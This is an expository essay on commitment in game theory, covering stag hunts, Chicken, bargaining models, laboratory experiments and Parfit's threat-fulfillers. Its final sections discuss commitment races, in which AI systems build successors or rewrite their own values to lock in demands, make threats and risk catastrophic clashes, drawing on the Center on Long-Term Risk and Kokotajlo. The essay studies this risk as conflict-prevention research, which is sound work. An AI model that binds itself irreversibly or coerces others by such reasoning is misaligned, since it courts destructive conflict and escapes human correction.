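Having several commitment periods matters for a similar reason. With only one period, both players could delete C and D and play A, because each fears that they would both play B if it kept all its actions.

Dutta and Ishii assume that each player sees everything the other deletes. Suppose instead that the partner notices a commitment to stag with probability q, and otherwise keeps hunting hare. A hunter who commits then expects a payoff of 4q − 0.1, which is more than 3 only if q is above 77.5%. False alarms are a bigger problem than missed commitments. If the partner sometimes mistakenly sees a commitment when nobody has made one, Bagwell's argument applies, and it is again an equilibrium for both to hunt hare, even if errors are rare.

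Finally, players might randomise in the commitment periods. In another of Dutta and Ishii's examples, both players get 2 if they match on A and 1 if they match on B, but each loses 3 or 4 if they fail to match. With a commitment cost of 0.1, in one equilibrium each player commits to B about 81% of the time, stays passive 9% of the time and renounces 10% of the time. Committing to B is worth the cost because if both stay passive, or both renounce, they randomise in the final game and lose 1 each on average. Each player's expected payoff is only 0.9, although both could get 2 by matching on A. Dutta and Ishii set such equilibria aside, partly because the equilibria depend on the exact costs of commitment.

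The stag hunt doesn't need this last assumption. A hunter can always get 3 by hunting hare without committing to it, so accepting a lower payoff to commit to hare makes no sense, whatever the other hunter does. Once nobody commits to hare, committing to stag guarantees 3.9, so no hunter will accept an average payoff below that. Players in the other example commit to B because being left uncommitted is dangerous there, whereas an uncommitted hunter can safely hunt hare.

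### Where the option adds equilibria or makes them worse

In earlier models, commitment seemed to make outcomes harder to predict. As Dutta and Ishii describe them, Renou (2009) and Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2009) let players restrict their own actions without penalty before they play. Every pure equilibrium of the original game survives, and some outcomes that weren't equilibria become possible, including efficient ones. Renou allows one round of commitment, while Bade, Haeringer and Renou allow several but find that the number of rounds makes no difference in the games they study.

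Players may also escape a bad equilibrium if they act at different times. In *Asynchronicity and coordination in common and opposing interest games*, Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues (2014) study players who prepare their actions before a deadline and get chances to revise them at random moments. If there are two players and one outcome is best for both, it is the only equilibrium outcome. In Dutta and Ishii's model, players reach the best outcome even though they act simultaneously in every period.

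They warn, however, that the benefit doesn't extend to all games, and they give an example in which commitment can make both players worse off:

| | Column: A | Column: B | Column: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: A | 8, 8 | 10, 0 | 4, 2 |
| Row: B | 0, 10 | 6, 6 | 3, 5 |
| Row: C | 2, 4 | 5, 3 | −1, −1 |

A is dominant for both players, so without commitment they each get 8. The option to commit preserves this equilibrium but adds a second, in which both delete A, play B and get 6 minus the cost. If Column deletes A and Row keeps it, Row will play A because it is dominant. Column then responds with C, and Row gets 4. Row therefore does better to delete A too, and the same is true for Column.

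Column could also have deleted C, but it needs C to deter Row from keeping A. The published version of the paper, *Dynamic commitment games, efficiency and coordination* (Dutta and Ishii, 2016), describes this tradeoff between commitment and deterrence. The more actions a player deletes, the more firmly it commits to the remaining ones, but the fewer it has for punishing the other player.

Sometimes a player has to wait for the other to delete something first. In the next game, the only equilibrium is for both players to play B, although both would prefer to play A.

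| | Column: A | Column: B | Column: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: A | 3, 3 | 0, 7 | −3, 2 |
| Row: B | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | −2, −1 |
| Row: C | 7, −3 | −1, −2 | −4, −4 |

If the other player plays A, Row is tempted to exploit this by playing C, and Column by playing B. If Column deleted B first, Row would commit to C and get 7. But if Row deletes C first, Column can safely delete B, and A is then the best choice for both. Each gets 3, minus the cost of deleting an action, instead of 1. Dutta and Ishii see this as a reason some negotiations need gradual, one-sided concessions in a particular order. The players may still never start deleting actions, because both playing B remains an equilibrium.

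### Waiting as a signal

So far, the threat to commit to the better action has ruled out the bad outcome. In *Coordination via delay*, Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger (2023) study the opposite case, in which players can commit early only to the safe action. Suppose each stag hunter can take a hare immediately or wait. A hunter who waits learns whether the other has taken a hare, and then chooses between hare and stag.

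Jin and colleagues add one assumption about preferences. If two choices are equally good for a player, it prefers the one that is better for the other. This amounts to an infinitesimal benevolent weight in Lecouteux's sense, too small to make a player give up any payoff of its own. They then eliminate strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse:

1. A hunter who has seen the other take a hare should not go after the stag, since it would get nothing.
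2. A hunter who plans to hunt hare whatever happens gets 3 whether it waits or not. But if it waits, the other may take this as a sign that it will hunt the stag, and end up with nothing. A hunter with the slightest goodwill therefore takes its hare immediately.
3. A hunter who waits must then be planning to hunt the stag if the other waits too. Waiting gives 4 if the other also waits and 3 if it doesn't, so it is at least as good as taking a hare now and sometimes better.

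Both therefore wait and then hunt the stag. In the simultaneous game, even strong benevolence couldn't remove the equilibrium in which both hunt hare. With the option to delay, slight benevolence is enough to remove it, provided each player also expects the other to be slightly benevolent.

The argument depends on players ruling out strategies step by step. Subgame perfect equilibrium alone still allows both players to take a hare immediately, or to wait and then hunt hare anyway. The result also depends on which action is irreversible. If neither is, first-period choices are just talk, and players may ignore them. If only hunting stag is irreversible, two players will hunt it, because either can commit first and be sure that the other will follow. With three or more players, one player committing first isn't enough, because each of the others still has to worry about whether the rest will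 follow.

### The delay option in the laboratory

Jin and colleagues tested this on students at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, using a minimum-effort game, in which the lowest effort by any member determines whether the group succeeds. In groups of four, each player chose between a risky action and a safe one. The risky action earned 55 points if all four chose it and 5 if anyone didn't, while the safe action always earned 45. The risky action therefore had the higher expected payoff only if a player was more than 80% confident that all three others would choose it. In the main comparison, 21 groups played the ordinary game for 15 rounds, and another 21 played it with the option to delay.

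Without the option to commit, all four group members took the risky action in only 14% of cases, and participants averaged 42.4 points, less than they could have guaranteed by choosing the safe action. With the option, groups succeeded more than 60% of the time and participants averaged 49.6 points. In every round, over 70% of participants with the option planned to wait and then take the risky action only if everyone else had waited. About 15% chose the safe action immediately, and 10% waited but then chose the safe action anyway.

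The option to delay helped less when participants met new partners in each of ten rounds. Without the option, all four group members took the risk in only 0.6% of cases, and the option raised this by an estimated 17 percentage points. But participants with the option averaged about 43.7 points, which was less than the safe 45 and not significantly more than those without it. One exception in a group of four was enough to make the group fail, even if most people who waited then took the risk. In the groups that failed, more people had waited and taken the risk, and they got 5 points each.

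Jin and colleagues also checked their assumption about goodwill. They asked participants in the delay sessions with changing partners to choose whether a stranger would get 15 points or 5, without giving up any points themselves, and to predict what others would choose. Of 160 people, 144 gave the stranger 15 and expected others to do the same, and this group used the predicted strategy 68% of the time. Six people gave 15 but didn't expect others to, and they took the safe action immediately 72% of the time. This pattern fits the theory, though six people is a very small group.

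In further sessions with fixed groups, the researchers changed which action was binding. When participants could commit early only to the *risky* action, groups succeeded about 33 percentage points less often than with the delay option, and not significantly more often than with no early move. In theory, the option to commit early to the risky action solves the two-player stag hunt, but it did little to help these groups of four.

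### When players have different information

Early action can also reveal what a player knows. Brindisi, Çelen and Hyndman (2014), in *The effect of endogenous timing on coordination under asymmetric information*, study two players who choose whether and when to invest, each with its own information about the state of the economy. A player who is optimistic enough invests immediately, which may persuade the other to invest when its own information would have led it to stay out.

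The early investment affects the other player in two ways. It suggests that the economy is in good shape, which Brindisi and colleagues call the learning effect. It also removes any doubt about whether the first player will invest, which they call the complementarity effect. In the stag hunt, the players already know the value of the stag, so an early commitment has only the complementarity effect.

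In theory, players do better on average when they can choose their timing than when they must act simultaneously. Brindisi and Hyndman (2011), an earlier version of the paper, reports that participants in an experiment earned significantly more when they could choose their timing, but that the learning effect influenced behaviour more than the complementarity effect. Part of the benefit of early commitment may therefore disappear when both players already know the same facts.

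### When players disagree about the best outcome

Dutta and Ishii's rules don't determine which player gets its way in the battle of the sexes and in Chicken. In every equilibrium without randomising in the commitment periods, exactly one player commits and the other gives way, because if neither committed, at least one could do better by committing to its favourite action. In Chicken, the players also lose any chance of both yielding, which would give them 2 each, because if one committed to yielding, the other would insist.

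The players would care less about who leads if the leader compensated the follower. In the battle of the sexes, a payment of 0.5 from the player who gets its favourite would leave both with 1.5. Ogbo, Elgarig and Han (2020), in *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments*, build such payments into an evolutionary model. Two firms each choose a high-benefit or a low-benefit technology, and each loses part of the benefit if both choose the same one. With their main figures for costs and benefits, and a market in which matching firms keep only a fifth of the benefit, a firm's payoffs are:

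| | Other firm: high | Other firm: low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.2 | 5 |
| Low | 1 | −0.6 |

As in Chicken, each firm wants to take the high technology and have the other settle for the low one. Before they choose, a firm can propose an agreement to take different technologies, and the proposer pays the cost of arranging it. If this cost is 1 and the proposer takes the high technology, the proposer also pays the other firm 1.5, so each ends up with 2.5. A firm that accepts the agreement and then breaks it must pay the other a penalty.

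Ogbo and colleagues simulate a population of 100 firms that tend to imitate the more successful ones. Some propose agreements, some only accept them, some refuse, and some accept and then break them. Proposers do well if arranging an agreement costs less than the two firms gain in total by choosing different technologies. With the payoffs above, that limit is 5.6. The penalty for breaking an agreement must also be large enough, but here even zero would be enough, because a firm that promises to take the low technology and then takes the high one gets only 0.2 and forfeits its compensation. In a prisoner's dilemma, a firm gains by breaking a promise to cooperate, so the penalty must be much larger.

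Agreements become less useful as competition weakens. When arranging an agreement costs 1, proposers are likely to prevail only if matching firms keep less than about 58% of the benefit. Well above 58%, agreements bring no improvement and can lower the average payoff. In groups of five, proposers do best when the market has room for some but not all of the firms to use the high technology. When all five can use it without competing, firms have nothing to coordinate, and proposers lose out to firms that never pay for an agreement.

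These results assume that firms can enforce the payments and agree on what counts as fair compensation. In the model, when two proposers meet, only one of them arranges the deal, with an equal chance for each, so two firms never commit to rival terms.

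## When does the option to commit cause a race and a clash?

In Ogbo and colleagues' model, a rule lets only one firm arrange the deal. Without such a rule, two players who both want to lead can commit at the same time. In a commitment race, each player hurries to commit before it learns of the other's commitment. A clash occurs when the players' commitments cannot all be met.

### Chicken with one early move

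In Chicken, a driver gets 3 for insisting alone, 1 for yielding alone, 2 if both yield and 0 in a crash. Now suppose the drivers can commit early, as in Hamilton and Slutsky's action commitment game, and play the mixed equilibrium, worth 1.5 to each, if both wait. Row's payoffs are then:

| Row's payoff | Column commits to insisting | Column commits to yielding | Column waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row commits to insisting | 0 | 3 | 3 |
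| Row commits to yielding | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Row waits | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |

Committing to yielding is never better than waiting, and it is worse unless Column is certain to commit to insisting. That leaves two serious options. If Column commits to insisting with probability q and otherwise waits, Row expects

- 3(1 − q) from committing to insisting;
- q + 1.5(1 − q) from waiting.

These are equal at q = 0.6, so in the symmetric equilibrium each driver commits to insisting with probability 0.6 and has an expected payoff of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2.

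The drivers crash if both commit, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. They both wait with probability 0.16, and then crash a quarter of the time, which adds 0.04. The option to commit thus raises the chance of a crash from 25% to 40% and lowers each driver's expected payoff from 1.5 to 1.2. (In the battle of the sexes, the same option raised the expected payoff.)

The option to commit does more damage if the drivers have a good way to settle the matter without it. Suppose that if both wait, they toss a coin that both can see, and the loser yields. Each then expects a payoff of 2, and they never crash. With the option to commit early, each driver has a 50% chance of committing to insist, so they crash one time in four and each expects only 1.5.

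A more serious crash makes the drivers more cautious, but the option to commit early still leaves them worse off. If a crash gives each driver a payoff of −8, they crash only 1% of the time in the mixed equilibrium of the ordinary game. When they can commit early, each does so about 11% of the time, and the crash rate rises to about 2%. Each driver's expected payoff falls from 1.9 to 1.8.

Two other equilibria avoid the crash. In one, Row commits to insisting while Column waits and then yields, and in the other the roles are reversed. Van Damme and Hurkens show that every pure equilibrium of the original game can survive in this way when players choose their timing. But the two drivers have the same options and payoffs, so any reason within the game for Row to lead is also a reason for Column to lead, and they crash if both act on it.

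A difference between the players that the payoff table doesn't show might settle who leads. Schelling suggests that a player who can't receive messages may have an advantage if the other side knows this. News of a commitment can't deter such a player, so the other side has to hold back. This is hardly a reliable solution, though, because both players can make themselves unreachable.

### Locking in a demand before the other side can see it

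The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, gives an example in which two AIs want the same resource. Each can build a successor that is committed to demanding 60% of it. If only one does so, the other can accept the remaining 40%. But each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may commit to demanding 60% before either discovers the conflict.

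Suppose verification takes six hours. One AI locks in its demand at noon, and the other does the same at three o'clock, unaware of the first demand. If verification had taken one hour, the second AI would have known about the first demand by one o'clock and could have settled for 40%. Two moves can therefore cause a clash without being simultaneous, as long as they are closer together than the delay. Since each AI wants to be first, both have a reason to move as soon as they can, which brings their moves closer together.

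Suppose two AIs would split a resource equally if neither locked in a demand, but would destroy it in a clash if both did. If each can either demand 60% or wait, the same calculation as in Chicken gives a symmetric equilibrium in which each locks in its demand 20% of the time. They clash 4% of the time, and each expects 48% of the resource instead of 50%. If the only demand they can lock in is 90%, each does so 80% of the time. They then clash 64% of the time, and each expects 18%. Raising the demand makes locking it in more tempting because it increases the gain when the other AI waits and leaves less for an AI that waits while the other commits.

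Faster verification does not always help. If both AIs try to lock in the 60% demand from earlier, verification might arrive in time. In that case one of them, at random, turns out to have been first, and the other settles for 40%.

| Chance that verification arrives in time | Each AI tries to lock in 60% | Chance of a clash | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% of the time | 4% | 48% |
| 50% | 40% | 8% | 46% |
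| 80% | 100% | 20% | 40% |
| 90% | 100% | 10% | 45% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

As verification improves, clashes at first become more common, because trying to lock in a demand becomes less dangerous and both AIs try more often. Better verification reduces the number of clashes only once both AIs are certain to try. This model is very simple, but it suggests that a moderate improvement in verification could be worse than no improvement.

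To avoid a clash, an AI that locks in a demand for 60% could add a clause saying it will back down if it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an AI might refuse to add this clause because the other side could exploit it by demanding more. Suppose one AI adds the clause and will take whatever is left. If the other sees this, it can safely lock in 90%, leaving the first with 10%. It could have got at most 40% against an unconditional demand for 60%. Each AI would like the other to include the clause but would prefer to leave it out of its own commitment, so they are back in a game much like Chicken.

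The Center on Long-Term Risk also counts a change to an agent's values or decision theory as a commitment, so agents that change themselves instead of building successors run the same risk.

### Crawford: uncertain costs of backing down

People who make a demand can usually retreat from it, but they may not know in advance how much they will lose by doing so. Vincent Crawford built a model around this uncertainty in 1982. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) describes his model as the first formal analysis of Schelling's ideas about commitment in bargaining.

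Two players each demand a share of a pie. If the demands are compatible, they both get what they asked for and split anything left over. If not, each must decide whether to stick to its demand or back down and accept what the other leaves. If both stick, they get nothing. A player that backs down suffers a penalty, whose size it learns only after making its demand. It never learns the size of the other player's penalty.

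Suppose backing down either costs nothing or costs more than the whole pie is worth. A player with the high cost never backs down, so two players who have made incompatible demands reach an impasse if both have high costs. If each independently has a high cost with probability h, incompatible demands lead to an impasse with probability h².

A player makes an aggressive demand hoping that retreating will have a high cost for it but not for the other player, who will then give way. If its own cost turns out to be zero, it can simply retreat. When the probability h of a high cost is 0.3, each player is the only one unable to retreat 21% of the time, and both are stuck 9% of the time. Dutta analyses a slightly modified version of the model and proves that every equilibrium involves some risk of impasse whenever h is below one half, which is also when a player is more likely to be stuck alone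 than with the other.

For any h between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the players reach an impasse with probability h². They may therefore make incompatible demands even when both are almost certain to be stuck with them, and so lose the pie almost every time. However, Dutta's result does not rule out equilibria without any risk of impasse when h is high. Crawford's original version fixes in advance what each player gets if both back down. Dutta instead derives these payoffs from the players' demands and finds that the risk of impasse remains.

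Dutta then asks what happens if each player, before deciding whether to back down, learns how much the other would lose by doing so. He thinks this is common in politics, where a leader who retreats loses the support of an audience. In India, for example, the campaigner Anna Hazare and the government made conflicting demands about an anti-corruption bill. Rallies and opinion polls showed both sides that Hazare had more to lose by retreating, and the government backed down.

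Knowing the costs of backing down does not prevent an impasse if those costs can only be zero or prohibitive. The result changes if intermediate costs are possible and the players observe them with a small amount of noise. Suppose the pie is worth 100, Row demands 80 and Column demands 60, and either would lose 30 by backing down. Row would be left with 40 − 30 = 10 after backing down. Row's larger demand would leave Column with 20 − 30 = −10, so Column holds firm, Row backs down, and Column gets 60.

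If backing down would cost each player only 10, either might be willing to do it. Here Dutta uses a result about games with slightly noisy information, which implies that the players reach the risk-dominant outcome, where Row again backs down. Each player therefore wants to make the *smaller* of two incompatible demands, so no pair of incompatible demands is stable. Dutta proves that there is no impasse in equilibrium if both players face the same uncertain cost, or if their costs are independent and high costs are at least as likely as under a uniform distribution.

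### Muthoo: retreat at a known cost

*A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) removes the uncertainty. Both players know from the start how much each would lose by retreating, and a larger retreat means a larger loss. If their demands conflict, they get the Nash bargaining solution, which is the division that maximises the product of the players' gains from agreeing, here after subtracting what each loses by retreating. Under some assumptions about these losses, there is only one equilibrium, and it has no impasse. A player gets a larger share if it would lose more from each additional concession.

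*Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) reaches a similar conclusion without the Nash bargaining solution. As in Crawford's model, players whose demands conflict must each stick to their demand or accept the other's offer. Suppose a player that backs down takes a penalty of k points for each point it concedes, with k = 1 for both players.

If Row demands 90 out of 100, Column can do better by demanding 30 than by accepting the remaining 10. The demands then exceed the 100 available by 20, and a player that backs down loses 20 on top of what it concedes. Column would end up with 10 − 20 = −10 by backing down, so it will stick to its demand. Row would end up with 70 − 20 = 50, so it will back down. Column gets 30, and Row would have done better to demand less.

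This reasoning rules out very unequal divisions, but several others remain. In equilibrium the two demands always add up to exactly 100, and Row's demand falls within these ranges:

| Row's cost per point conceded | Column's cost per point conceded | Row's possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33 to 67 |
| 3 | 1 | 60 to 80 |
| 10 | 10 | 48 to 52 |

Row benefits from a larger penalty for retreating, so if it could modify itself, it would have a reason to increase that penalty. Column has the same reason, and the two might compete to be more stubborn. As long as they know each other's penalties before they make their demands, this competition changes how they divide the pie but doesn't stop them from agreeing. The larger both penalties are, the more precisely their ratio determines the players' shares.

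The risk of a clash returns if players choose their costs in secret or at the same time, because each may then make a demand that would work only against a more flexible opponent.

### Ellingsen and Miettinen: small costs and unreliable commitments

In the models so far, a player can make a demand for free but may have to pay to abandon it. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Disagreement and Authority* (2007), a negotiator instead pays a small amount to make a commitment and then cannot revoke it. Both negotiators are rational and know the size of the surplus, yet they probably won't agree in the only symmetric equilibrium.

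The small cost of committing undermines compromise. Suppose each negotiator plans to commit to half of a pie worth 100. Either can save the cost by waiting and still get 50, because the other claims only half. But if one waits, the other can commit to nearly the whole pie. The same kind of cost helped the stag hunters in Dutta and Ishii's model because the follower there did as well as the leader, whereas here the leader gains at the follower's expense.

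In a simplified version, each negotiator can either commit to taking a whole pie worth 100 or wait, and they share it equally if both wait. Committing costs 1. If the other commits with probability q, committing gives 100(1 − q) − 1 and waiting gives 50(1 − q). The two payoffs are equal when q is 0.98. If each negotiator commits with that probability, both commit at once 96% of the time, and each expects a payoff of 1. In each of the two pure equilibria, one side gets the whole pie. That is why Ellingsen and Miettinen argue that the only alternative to costly conflict is a very unequal relationship of authority.

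In their 2008 model, a negotiator that tries to commit succeeds only with probability s and otherwise has to back down. This chance of failure weakens each commitment, but it also gives a follower a reason to resist, since the leader's commitment may not hold. According to Dutta, the result is that both negotiators demand the entire surplus, and there is always some risk of disagreement.

In the simplified version, suppose the other negotiator tries to commit to everything. Waiting gives 50 if that attempt fails and nothing if it succeeds, so it averages 50(1 − s). Trying to commit as well gives the whole pie if only one's own attempt succeeds and 50 if both fail, so it averages 50(1 − s²), which is higher by 50s(1 − s). Trying to commit is therefore better unless the attempt itself reduces the negotiator's payoff by more than this difference, and it is clearly better if the other negotiator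 waits.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Gain from trying instead of waiting, if the other tries | Chance of impasse | Each negotiator's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 | 25% | 37.5 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 81% | 9.5 |
| 99% | 0.5 | 98% | 1.0 |

These figures leave out the small cost of trying to commit. The game now resembles a prisoner's dilemma more than Chicken. Whatever the other does, each negotiator does better by trying to commit, although each would get 50 if neither tried. The equilibria in which one side follows without trying to commit have disappeared.

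This prediction depends on details of the model. Here, a demand's greediness doesn't affect the chance that the commitment holds, but in Dutta's version with intermediate costs, a greedier demand makes the other side more stubborn. Dutta also reports 2010 work by Li suggesting that the predicted waste may depend on whether negotiators choose their demand and try to commit to it at the same time or in sequence.

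*Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) studies commitments that wear off at random times. A negotiator whose commitment has lapsed can make a new one, and the talks can go on indefinitely. Both negotiators start with incompatible commitments and lose time waiting for one of these to lapse before they agree. They agree on more equal terms when commitments lapse sooner, because a negotiator who is free to accept an offer then loses less by waiting for the other's commitment to lapse.

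### Do people clash in the laboratory?

In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) tested commitments that were free and impossible to revoke. Their 288 participants in Jena played an ultimatum game over 12 euros for 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

In one version, nobody could commit beforehand. In another, the responder could first commit to refusing anything below a certain amount. Selfish responders should then have insisted on 10 euros, leaving the proposer no better off than with no deal. In a third version, both players could commit at the same time.

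Responders who could commit asked for about 6.4 euros on average, and none asked for 10. Most commitments were close to an equal split. When both players could commit, responders were less likely to ask for more than 6 euros, and proposers also tended to commit to half. In the later rounds, pairs in both versions with commitment almost always reached a deal. Pairs without commitment still failed to agree a significant number of times, because responders refused low offers.

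This encouraging result comes from a weak test of the race, because in theory only the responder has a reason to commit. A proposer who waits can always offer exactly what the responder has committed to and keep the rest, so the proposer gains nothing by committing. In Crawford's and Ellingsen and Miettinen's models, both sides have a reason to commit. Twelve euros also has a fair division that is obvious to both players. Two countries that disagree about what is fair would have more trouble finding compatible commitments. Chlaß and Miettinen think that people's behaviour reflects reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities.

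In a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, responders chose both a minimum offer and a penalty for accepting less. Proposers conceded more to responders whose penalty was large enough to bind them, yet responders often chose a smaller one. Proposers could also commit, and the experiment varied whether responders learned of the proposer's commitment before making their own. Responders behaved the same either way, although in theory this information should matter a great deal, because a responder who can see the proposer's commitment can avoid a clash.

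An earlier experiment, by Fershtman and Gneezy in 2001, comes closer to self-modification. One side of an ultimatum game had to send a delegate whose incentives the other side could see. Whichever side sent the delegate benefited, but only one side could send one, so there was no danger of two delegates having incompatible instructions.

### What a race needs

The examples of Chicken and the divided resource follow one formula. Let L be the leader's payoff, F the follower's, C each player's payoff from a clash, and V what each expects if neither can commit. Suppose each player either commits to the leader's action or waits, and that L is greater than V and F is greater than C. In the symmetric equilibrium, the option to commit changes a player's expected payoff by

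(L − V)(F − V) / (L − V + F − C)

The change is negative exactly when F is less than V. In Chicken, L is 3, F is 1, V is 1.5 and C is 0, so each player loses 0.3.

A race that harms both players therefore requires that the leader gain by committing and that the follower end up worse off than if nobody had led. Price-setting firms meet only the first condition, because the follower gains even more than the leader. Both conditions hold when players divide a fixed resource that they would otherwise have shared equally, because the leader's entire gain comes from the follower.

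Commitments must also be hard to reverse. If both players can always retreat without penalty, a demand binds nobody, and making it first gives no advantage. If retreating carries a penalty but both know exactly how large it is, as in Muthoo's model, players may compete for a larger share without reaching an impasse. A clash requires some chance that both are unable to back down, which they may discover only after making their demands.

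Finally, a clash requires verification to be slower than the players' commitments. If each player could see the other's commitment the moment it was made, whoever came second would give way. The players would still hurry, because committing first would still be an advantage, but they would not end up with incompatible demands. Where verification can fail, improving it modestly may encourage both players to risk committing, as in the 60% example.

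Players who foresee these conditions can sometimes agree to remove one. Schelling observes that negotiators often bind themselves by staking their reputation on a public demand. If both sides fear a stalemate, they may agree to keep the talks secret so that neither can bind itself this way.

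## Can better reasoning keep self-modifying agents out of the race?

Negotiators who foresee a stalemate can agree to talk in secret, which removes one way of causing it. Agents that can rewrite their own preferences or decision rules might also avoid a clash by thinking ahead. But an agent that thinks ahead also learns that it could gain by binding itself first. Philosophers encountered this problem while debating whether it is rational to keep promises and carry out threats.

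### Threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers

The philosopher David Gauthier argued that people who pursue their own interests should choose the dispositions that best serve those interests, rather than judge each act separately. A trustworthy person sometimes loses by keeping a promise, but others would exclude a known promise-breaker from deals worth more than those losses. Gauthier concluded that it is rational to be trustworthy and to do whatever this disposition leads to. Parfit (1984) tested this view on threats in *Reasons and Persons*.

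He imagines people who cannot deceive one another and who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. In his sense, a threat is a plan that would hurt both sides if the person making it carried it out, so nobody believes threats. Then one of two people on a desert island turns himself into a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats. He has a bomb that could destroy the island, and he makes the other person his slave by threatening to set it off. The slave's life must remain worth living, or the slave would have no reason to give in.

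The payoffs of Chicken fit this story. Suppose each gets 2 if both are free, a master gets 3, a slave gets 1, and an explosion leaves both with 0. The slave can free himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, who never gives in to threats. The master sees the change and knows that another threat would end with him blowing up the island, so he stops making threats and both get 2.

The result depends on who changes first and what that person has foreseen. If the slave had been a threat-ignorer from the start, the master would have gained nothing by becoming a threat-fulfiller. But if the master becomes a threat-fulfiller first, he can warn the slave that he will carry out his threats even if the slave becomes a threat-ignorer. The slave would then get 0 by changing and 1 by staying as he is. In Parfit's story, the slave escapes only because the master did not make this threat.

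In a larger population, a threat-fulfiller gains most when nobody else ignores threats, and gains nothing when everybody does. With the payoffs above, threatening a stranger brings him 3 if the stranger gives in and 0 if not, while leaving the stranger alone brings him 2. If he can't tell in advance who will give in, he should make threats only if fewer than a third of the population are threat-ignorers. A threat-ignorer never gets more than 2, because his disposition only protects him from slavery. Parfit thinks each person could benefit from acquiring both dispositions whatever the others do, even though everyone might be worse off if they all did. Trustworthiness is different, because everyone is better off if everyone acquires it.

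Mistakes might leave everyone worse off. In the second part of the island story, the master forgets that his former slave now ignores threats, and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die. If the chance of such a lapse is e, becoming a threat-ignorer is worth 2(1 − e) on average, which is better than slavery if e is below one half. So it was rational to acquire the disposition to ignore threats, but Parfit argues that refusing to hand over the coconut was still irrational.

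Gauthier at first accepted that the refusal was rational. He later held that people needn't stick to a disposition once they know that acquiring it has made their lives worse. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit, 2001) responds by changing the story so that the disposition once saved the man's life and a rescue party has just landed. On Gauthier's revised view, the man should still refuse the coconut and die. Gauthier could instead say that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it is beneficial. But he would then lose his argument for keeping promises, since trustworthiness often stops being useful once the other side has done its part.

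This disagreement matters less for a commitment race than it might seem, because both philosophers accept that a self-interested person may have reason to acquire the disposition. They disagree only about whether the later act is rational, so someone who sides with Parfit can still want to become a threat-fulfiller. But Gauthier argued that people who consider nuclear retaliation irrational could not intend it, so they might first have to change their beliefs about rationality. That would be hard for a person, but perhaps easy for an agent that can edit its own decision rule.

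### The argument for a race

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, applies similar reasoning to advanced AI systems that can modify themselves. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some agents choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists, in a deliberately narrow sense.
2. A consequentialist gives in to a credible commitment that it has learned of, if giving in is its best response. It also threatens others when it expects them to give in without retaliating.
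3. Each consequentialist therefore gains by committing before it learns of the others' commitments, so that they have to adapt to it.
4. An agent that commits early has had less time to think, and knows less about the world and the other agents.
5. Two agents may therefore make commitments in ignorance of each other that lock in a disaster for both.

The models in the previous section support steps 2 and 3, and some prove that clashes can occur even if players understand the game perfectly. Step 4 adds that the race makes the commitments worse. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game by taking most of a growing pot. Both benefit from letting the pot grow, but each wants to take it just before the other does. In the race, the agents would all benefit from learning more before they commit, but each is tempted to commit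 a little before the others.

Step 5 doesn't require either agent to be greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide to resist and heavily punish bullies. One considers it bullying for a player to demand more than its share under the Nash bargaining solution, the division with the largest product of gains. The other sets the limit at the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most it could hope to get.

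For example, suppose two agents share 100 units of a resource and get nothing if they fight. The first can use all 100, but the second only 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 and the second about 33, which is two thirds of the most each could use. If each has locked in the standard that favours itself, they demand 117 units in total, and each regards the other as a bully. If each had locked in the standard that favours the other, they would have demanded only 83. Both standards have respectable mathematical justifications, so an agent could adopt either in good faith.

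The argument is informal, and Kokotajlo introduced it as a set of "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held". He says the stakes justify much more work on preventing disastrous commitments, without claiming that such commitments are the most likely outcome. No theorem establishes how much thought an agent would sacrifice to commit sooner, or how often agents would lock in incompatible standards.

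### "Early" is not a time on the clock

In *The Commitment Races problem*, committing first means committing before learning of the other agent's commitment, regardless of clock time. Suppose one AI commits at noon and another at three o'clock. If the noon AI had already read the other's code, predicted what it would do at three, and adapted to that, then the three o'clock commitment came first in this sense.

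An agent can therefore lose its lead just by thinking. If it reasons long enough about another agent, it may discover a commitment by that agent and then want to give in, so it has a reason to bind itself before it finds out. In most decisions an agent can ignore information that doesn't help it, but a consequentialist can't ignore a commitment it has discovered, because its choices depend on everything it knows about their consequences.

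Kokotajlo thinks the pressure is greatest in acausal bargaining, where agents that may never communicate decide what to do by reasoning about each other. Many other agents might be predicting what such an agent thinks, so it can't bluff, and each further thought could weaken its position.

### Would capable agents see the danger?

One objection is that an intelligent agent would foresee the clash and choose a wiser commitment. Kokotajlo agrees that agents would weigh the benefits of further thought, but argues that the race still makes them commit sooner than would otherwise be best. An AI might eventually become much wiser than people but bind itself before then. He also considers whether an AI gullible enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for other silly arguments too, and so be harmless. He hopes this is true but wouldn't rely on it.

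An agent could also control the order in which it learns things. It might study bargaining in general but put off thinking in detail about particular opponents until it has settled on a good policy. That would let it think for longer without discovering commitments that would sway it. However, a good general theory of bargaining also predicts what typical agents will commit to, so the two kinds of thinking may be hard to separate.

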